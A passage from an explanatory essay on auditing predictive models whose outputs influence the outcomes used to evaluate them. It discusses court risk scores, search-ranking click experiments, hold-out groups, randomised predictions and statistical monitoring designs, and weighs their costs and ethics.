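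Lee and colleagues also describe two studies of courts. In a randomised trial, giving judges a pretrial risk score had little overall effect on their decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. In Virginia, higher risk scores led judges to give longer felony sentences and lower scores led them to give shorter ones, though judges were lenient with young defendants and used the scores less over time. Using the scores didn't produce the expected gains in public safety.

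The Virginia result shows an effect on decisions and no change in the average outcome, but outcomes could still have changed in a way that distorts an audit. Suppose longer sentences prevented some crimes by people with high scores, while shorter sentences allowed the same number of extra crimes by people with low scores. The total would stay the same, but the two groups' crime rates would move closer together, making the score look less accurate. An auditor therefore needs to know how outcomes changed at each level of the score.

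### Search results and clicks

The largest effects come from search engines. A search engine ranks pages partly by predicting which ones a user will find relevant. Clicks are a convenient outcome for auditing the ranking, but any effect the ranking has on clicks distorts the audit.

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured this effect without the search companies' cooperation, using a browser extension that changed the results page before the user saw it. Each time a participant searched on Google, the extension randomly chose between the normal page and six altered versions. Three versions swapped two of the top three results, two hid advertisements or shopping boxes, and one combined hiding with a swap. On Bing, the extension only swapped the first two results. From September 2023 to January 2024, 85 people made 56,971 clicks. The researchers kept 45,625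 of these after removing each person's first four days and other unreliable data.

On Google, the first result normally got 43% of clicks. When it swapped places with the second result, its share fell to 24%, a 44% drop. When it moved down two places, its share fell by 27 percentage points, more than half. The second result lost 39% of its clicks when it moved down one place.

Advertisements and shopping boxes increased the effect. On pages that normally had a shopping box, the first result lost 66% of its clicks when it moved down one place and advertisements and the box appeared above or beside it, compared with being first on a page with neither. With only the box, the loss was 53%. These figures are less certain than the main result because they come from the 3.2% of clicks made on such pages.

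In every arrangement, the top result got the most clicks on average. An auditor who checked only for this would have approved every arrangement, including those the researchers had scrambled. But the clicks did contain some information about relevance, because Google's original first result got more clicks in first place than the second or third result did when moved there. The auditor could see this only because the extension had shown different results in the same position.

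The researchers had contacted the participants personally, and the participants contributed an average of more than 500 clicks each. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about those 85 people than about Google users in general. However, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that the European Commission reported a similar effect in the UK for a move of two places. The effect seemed even larger on Bing, but that estimate is based on only about 600 searches.

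Other studies also found that layout affects clicks, although the effects vary in size. *Performative Power* (2022) uses an earlier observational study of search advertisements, in which moving from the second slot to the first added 0.48 clicks per 100 views to a base of 2.3, a 21% increase. *Market or Markets?* (2024) cites a natural experiment on Google's flight search, which appeared for some queries but not others because of small differences in wording. When it appeared, travel agencies got 65% more clicks on their advertisements and 55% fewer on their ordinary search results.

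An auditor can avoid this distortion by choosing a different outcome. If people rate the relevance of pages without seeing where the search engine placed them, the ranking can't influence their ratings. Clicks are easier to collect, but without random changes to the page, an auditor can't tell from them how much of a result's popularity comes from its position.

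## Randomised and statistical designs that recover usable outcomes

The search experiment could separate a page's relevance from its position because the extension rearranged results at random. Auditors of risk scores can use randomisation too. Most of the problems with outcomes come from how organisations collect them, so an auditor who can change how outcomes are collected may still be able to use them.

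Outcomes are worth recovering because no test of outputs alone can show that a predictor is inaccurate. Liu and colleagues cite an outside evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital alert. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, although it produced alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. An auditor who compared the alerts with patients' backgrounds would have learned nothing about the missed cases. Randomised designs can also show whether a predictor helps the people it scores.

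### Hold-out groups

A hold-out group is a random sample of people whose scores no decision-maker sees. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, developed the idea mainly for retraining. It lets a health service fit a new score to patients whose care the old score didn't influence. An auditor can use the same group in four steps:

1. Choose a random share of people before anyone sees their scores.
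2. Calculate their scores, but hide them from everyone who makes decisions.
3. Let those people get the usual care. Doctors can still treat them, but have to decide without the score.
4. When the outcomes arrive, compare people who have the same score inside and outside the group.

Suppose a model gives some patients a 30% risk of returning to hospital within a month. Doctors who see this score arrange extra follow-up, and 15% of their patients return. In the hold-out group, 30% of patients with the same score return.

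| Comparison | Rates | What the auditor learns |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and patients whose doctors saw it | 30% and 15% | Either the model overstates risk or the follow-up worked |
| Prediction and hold-out group | 30% and 30% | The model is right, on average, about risk under usual care |
| Hold-out group and patients whose doctors saw the score | 30% and 15% | Showing the score, with the care that followed, halved the risk |

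If 15% of the hold-out group had returned, the auditor would have concluded that the model predicts twice the true risk and that showing the score has no effect. An ordinary outcome audit gives the same result in both cases.

The 15% must be calculated over every patient with that score whose doctor saw it, including those who got no follow-up. For the same reason, patients who had a score but no treatment can't replace a hold-out group. Suppose half of the patients who score 30% have a 40% risk and half have a 20% risk, and doctors recognise and treat the sicker half. Only 20% of the untreated patients will return, so the model will appear to overestimate risk even though its predictions are right on average.

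With a hold-out group, the auditor could also have distinguished the two populations described earlier, one where the individual part of the score was noise and one where it was real, because the group's outcomes would follow the rates from before deployment. The auditor could use the same outcomes to check weak calibration in each context instead of assuming it.

The design fails if doctors apply what they learn from the scores they see to patients whose scores are hidden. A health service can reduce this problem by hiding scores from whole clinics, but then it needs more patients, because those in one clinic tend to resemble each other. Hiding scores also doesn't solve the problem of selective labels. A lender observes repayment only for applicants it accepts, so it would have to accept a random sample of the applicants its loan officers would refuse.

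### How many people to hold out, and at what cost

For retraining, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues treat the size of the group as a trade-off. Held-out people lose the benefit of the score, but everyone else gets a better score if the group is larger. In a simple case, let N be the number of people in total and n the number held out. Let δ be what each held-out person loses compared with having a perfect score, and let a/n be what each other person loses because the model learned from only n cases. The total loss, apart from a constant, is

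δn + aN/n

This is lowest when n = √(aN/δ), so a population four times as large needs a hold-out group only twice as large. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues applied a more general version to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin helps to prevent. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, they estimated that the best hold-out group would contain about 10,300 women, or 2.6%. A more flexible method gave 13,300 with almost the same number of expected cases, so the exact size matters little. They used synthetic records because they lacked the original patient data.

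An audit can often use a smaller group because its precision depends on the number of people held out and barely on the size of the population. With 200 held-out patients who score 30%, the auditor can estimate their true rate to within about six percentage points.

Wisconsin's dropout scores show what a hold-out group could have added. DEWS gave about 24,000 pupils in the four cohorts a high-risk label. If the state had hidden the label for a random 800 of them, it would have had about an 80% chance of detecting an average benefit of 4.8 points, the size that the regression discontinuity study estimated but could not confirm. If the benefit was real, the price would have been about 38 pupils who didn't graduate on time. (This assumes that schools wouldn't treat held-out pupils differently because of what they had learned from other pupils' labels.)

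Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, ask whether it is ethical to withhold a risk score from some patients so that the score can be retrained on their outcomes. They compare three ways to choose the group. A random sample without individual consent represents the population best, but doctors withhold useful information from patients who never agreed to it. Choosing whole hospitals or regions gives neighbours the same standard of care, but makes care depend on where people live. Asking for volunteers respects patients' choices, but some kinds of people volunteer more than others, so the retrained score may work badly for the rest. Chislett and colleagues add that consent doesn't excuse serious harm.

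They also argue that going without a hold-out group can hurt people, because a score that learns from treated patients may rate dangerous cases as safe. Both sides of this argument assume that the score is useful, but when a predictor is new, often nobody knows whether it is. Withholding it is then much easier to defend, so the best time to set up a hold-out group is at launch.

### Predictions assigned by a coin

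An organisation can also test whether predictions change outcomes before it has a model. *Actions Have Consequences* calls its test Outcome Performativity A/B Detection (OPAB). The organisation tosses a fair coin to give each person in a sample a "yes" or "no" prediction, and decision-makers act on it. The organisation then compares the two groups' outcomes with a standard significance test. Since the coin toss doesn't depend on anything about the person, a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the predictions.

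Let s be the sum of the outcome rates in the two groups and d the difference between them. At the usual 5% significance level, the paper estimates that each group needs

N = 3.84 × s(2 − s)/(2d²)

people. If 30% of one group and 15% of the other have the outcome, N is 60. But this is the size at which an average result only just reaches significance, so the test would miss the effect about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it takes about 120 people per group. For rates of 30% and 29%, the formula gives 16,000, and an 80% chance takes about 33,000.

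The paper's only test on real outcomes used a Japanese fashion website that had placed recommended items on the page at random. In the menswear data, position had a small but statistically significant effect on clicks, and samples of 100,000 detected it only 52% of the time. This mainly shows how many cases are needed to detect a weak effect, since position on a page is not really a prediction.

OPAB also assumes that predictions have a similar effect on everyone. If a "high risk" label helps half the people and harms the other half equally, the groups the test compares will have the same outcome rate, and the test will detect no effect. An auditor could repeat the test within each context, but this would need a larger sample.

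The ethical problem is worse than with a hold-out group. A held-out patient gets the care that was normal before the model, whereas a random "low risk" label might lead a doctor to omit a treatment the patient would otherwise have had. For that reason a hospital should not run this test on sepsis warnings, although a shop can run it on its web page.

### Predicting from predictions

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use ordinary records to estimate how predictions affect outcomes. They fit a second model that predicts the outcome from a person's features and the prediction that person received. If this model is right, an auditor can enter a different predictor's output and see what outcomes that predictor would produce.

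As the earlier example of a noisy score showed, two explanations can fit the same records when a predictor always gives the same output for the same features. Suppose there is one feature, x, the deployed predictor outputs 0.5x, and outcomes average 0.4x. One explanation is that x alone produces these outcomes and nobody reacts to the prediction. The other is that x contributes 0.2x directly and the prediction contributes 0.4 times its own value, which adds another 0.2x. If the organisation switches to a predictor that outputs 0.8x, outcomes will average 0.4x under the first explanation and 0.52x under the second.

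Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe three situations in which the records can separate the two:

- The predictions contain some randomness, for example because the organisation adds noise to protect privacy.
- The predictor is more complicated than the direct effect of the features. Suppose it outputs 0.5x + 0.5x² and outcomes average 0.4x + 0.2x². If the direct effect of x is a straight line, the curve must come from the prediction, whose effect is therefore 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.
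- The predictor gives yes/no labels, so people just above and below a cutoff get different labels. This is the idea behind the regression discontinuity study in Wisconsin.

The curved example works only if the direct effect of x on outcomes is linear. If that effect were curved, the same records could arise even if the prediction had no effect. A cutoff gives more convincing evidence, but the result applies to people far from the cutoff only if the label has the same effect on everyone.

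Randomising scores requires the weakest assumptions, and the random changes can be small. Suppose a lender randomly adds or subtracts 0.05 from each score, and outcomes move by half of any change in the score. Default rates will then shift by 2.5 points in each direction, so the two groups will differ by 5 points. With default rates around 30%, the lender would need about 1,300 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting this difference. The lender couldn't learn from this what would happen if someone's score changed by 0.4, because no score changed that much. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that regulation currently prevents lenders from setting interest rates at random to learn how they affect repayment. The admissions experiment avoided the appearance of a lottery by choosing at random between two models of nearly equal accuracy.

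All of this requires the organisation to save each prediction with the person's features and outcome. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues simulated reactions to predictions in US census data and found that the method worked when one of the three conditions held. When none did, including the prediction made the second model worse at anticipating the effects of a new predictor.

### Monitoring patients who got standard care

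Some hospitals will neither hide scores nor randomise them. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, show that these hospitals can still monitor their algorithms using patients who received only standard care. These patients are a biased sample, so their overall error rate is misleading. The method instead tests whether outcomes have changed among patients with the same predicted risk.

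It works under either of two assumptions. The first is that, among patients with the same score and the same recorded facts, doctors' choice of whom to treat is unrelated to who would have done badly without treatment. The second is that doctors may use unrecorded information, but the resulting bias stays constant. In the example where doctors treat the sicker half of the patients who score 30%, the untreated patients have a rate of 20%, which is 10 points too low. If their rate rises to 30% next year and the bias is unchanged, the true average risk has risen from 30% to 40%.

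That assumption can easily fail. If the doctors stop trusting the model and no longer treat the sicker half, the rate among untreated patients also rises to 30%, although nobody's underlying risk has changed.

The monitoring procedure has four steps:

1. Use an initial period to estimate how outcomes relate to predictions among patients with standard care.
2. For each later patient with standard care, record how far the outcome departs from that relation.
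3. Add up these departures from every possible starting date to the present, and keep the largest total. Statisticians call this a CUSUM chart.
4. Raise an alarm if the total exceeds a limit, which comes from simulating the same patients with no change in the relation.

In simulations, the false alarm rate approached its 10% target once the initial period was long enough. The method detected deterioration much more slowly when doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and the model had deteriorated most for those patients, because few of them remained in the data. On real surgical records, the method raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic about a calculator that predicts nausea after surgery.

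Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, simulated six monitoring procedures for a model that predicts hospital readmission, half of them with randomised treatment. They also tried a simple procedure that ignored the model's influence on treatment. It was the fastest to detect some changes and among the slowest to detect others. Randomising treatment replaces an assumption about doctors' choices, but it sped up detection only when the change affected patients on the treatment that doctors otherwise chose less often.

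### Changes in who arrives

Predictions can also change people's features, which makes earlier output test results out of date. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) distinguishes changes that a model causes from those with outside causes, such as an ageing population. Ordinary monitors can detect a change but can't identify which kind it is.

*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test called CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection (CB-PDD). Suppose a bank screens payments for fraud, and fraudsters repeat whatever gets through. The bank divides payments into bands by size, flags every payment in alternate bands and lets the others pass, whatever its model predicts. It swaps the flagged and unflagged bands after every 1,000 payments, for many rounds. If fraud keeps growing in whichever bands are currently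 unflagged, the flags are probably influencing it, because a change with an outside cause would be unlikely to follow the swaps.

Gower-Winter and colleagues tested this on simulated streams of 100,000 cases. They also added artificial feedback to three real datasets, because they knew of none with confirmed feedback. Detection was nearly perfect on the loan and water quality data, except when the feedback was very weak. It failed on the credit card data, where only 0.17% of payments were fraudulent. In some settings, the test falsely detected feedback in up to 20% of runs despite a 1% significance level, though the researchers describe false detections as rare.

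The method also has to run before the model and the population settle into a stable state, because afterwards there is nothing left to detect. It requires the bank to misclassify some payments on purpose.

### The designs compared

| Design | Data needed | Time needed | Ethical cost | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward rounding baseline | Context and outputs | None after the predictor has run | Very low, since nobody's treatment changes | How closely do outputs follow background? |
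| Hold-out group | Hidden scores and outcomes for a random group | Until outcomes arrive | Some people lose any benefit of the score | Are predictions accurate, and does showing them help? |
| OPAB | Outcomes after random predictions | Until outcomes arrive, but possibly before launch | People act on false information | Do predictions change outcomes? |
| Predicting from predictions | Features, saved predictions and outcomes | Until outcomes arrive | None with existing records, some if predictions must be randomised | What would a different predictor cause? |
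| Conditional monitoring | Predictions, treatments and outcomes over time | An initial period, then until enough changed outcomes arrive | Low, since care doesn't change | Has the link between predictions and outcomes changed? |
| CB-PDD | A long stream of labelled cases | Many rounds | Deliberate errors | Do predictions change which cases arrive later? |

The backward rounding baseline is the cheapest and fastest design in the table, but it is used to answer a different question from all the others. An organisation that launches a predictor could use it in the first week and start a hold-out group on the same day.

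### When the auditor can't randomise

Hold-out groups and random predictions need the cooperation of whoever runs the predictor. A journalist, a researcher or a rejected applicant can't make a bank hide its scores. Even a cooperative organisation may have to refuse, because the law forbids it or because, as Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues acknowledge, leaving even one person without a score would be unacceptable. Nor can anyone randomise decisions that an organisation made years ago. (Outsiders can sometimes randomise on the user's side, as the browser extension did, but a loan applicant can't install one.)

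An outside auditor can still test whether context predicts the model's outputs and apply the bound on yes/no labels. If the model influences decisions only through its flags, the auditor can also check the outcomes of people the model didn't flag.

Auditors who have treatment records and know how well a treatment works can limit how much it could have distorted the outcomes. Suppose again that a model gives patients a 30% risk and 15% return to hospital. Doctors treated 60% of them, the return rate was 15% among both treated and untreated patients, and trials suggest that the treatment at most halves the risk. Without treatment, at most 30% of the treated patients would have returned, so the rate for the whole group would have been at most 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 15% = 24%. The model's 30% was therefore too high even if the treatment halved the risk, although the auditor can't say what the true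 risk was.
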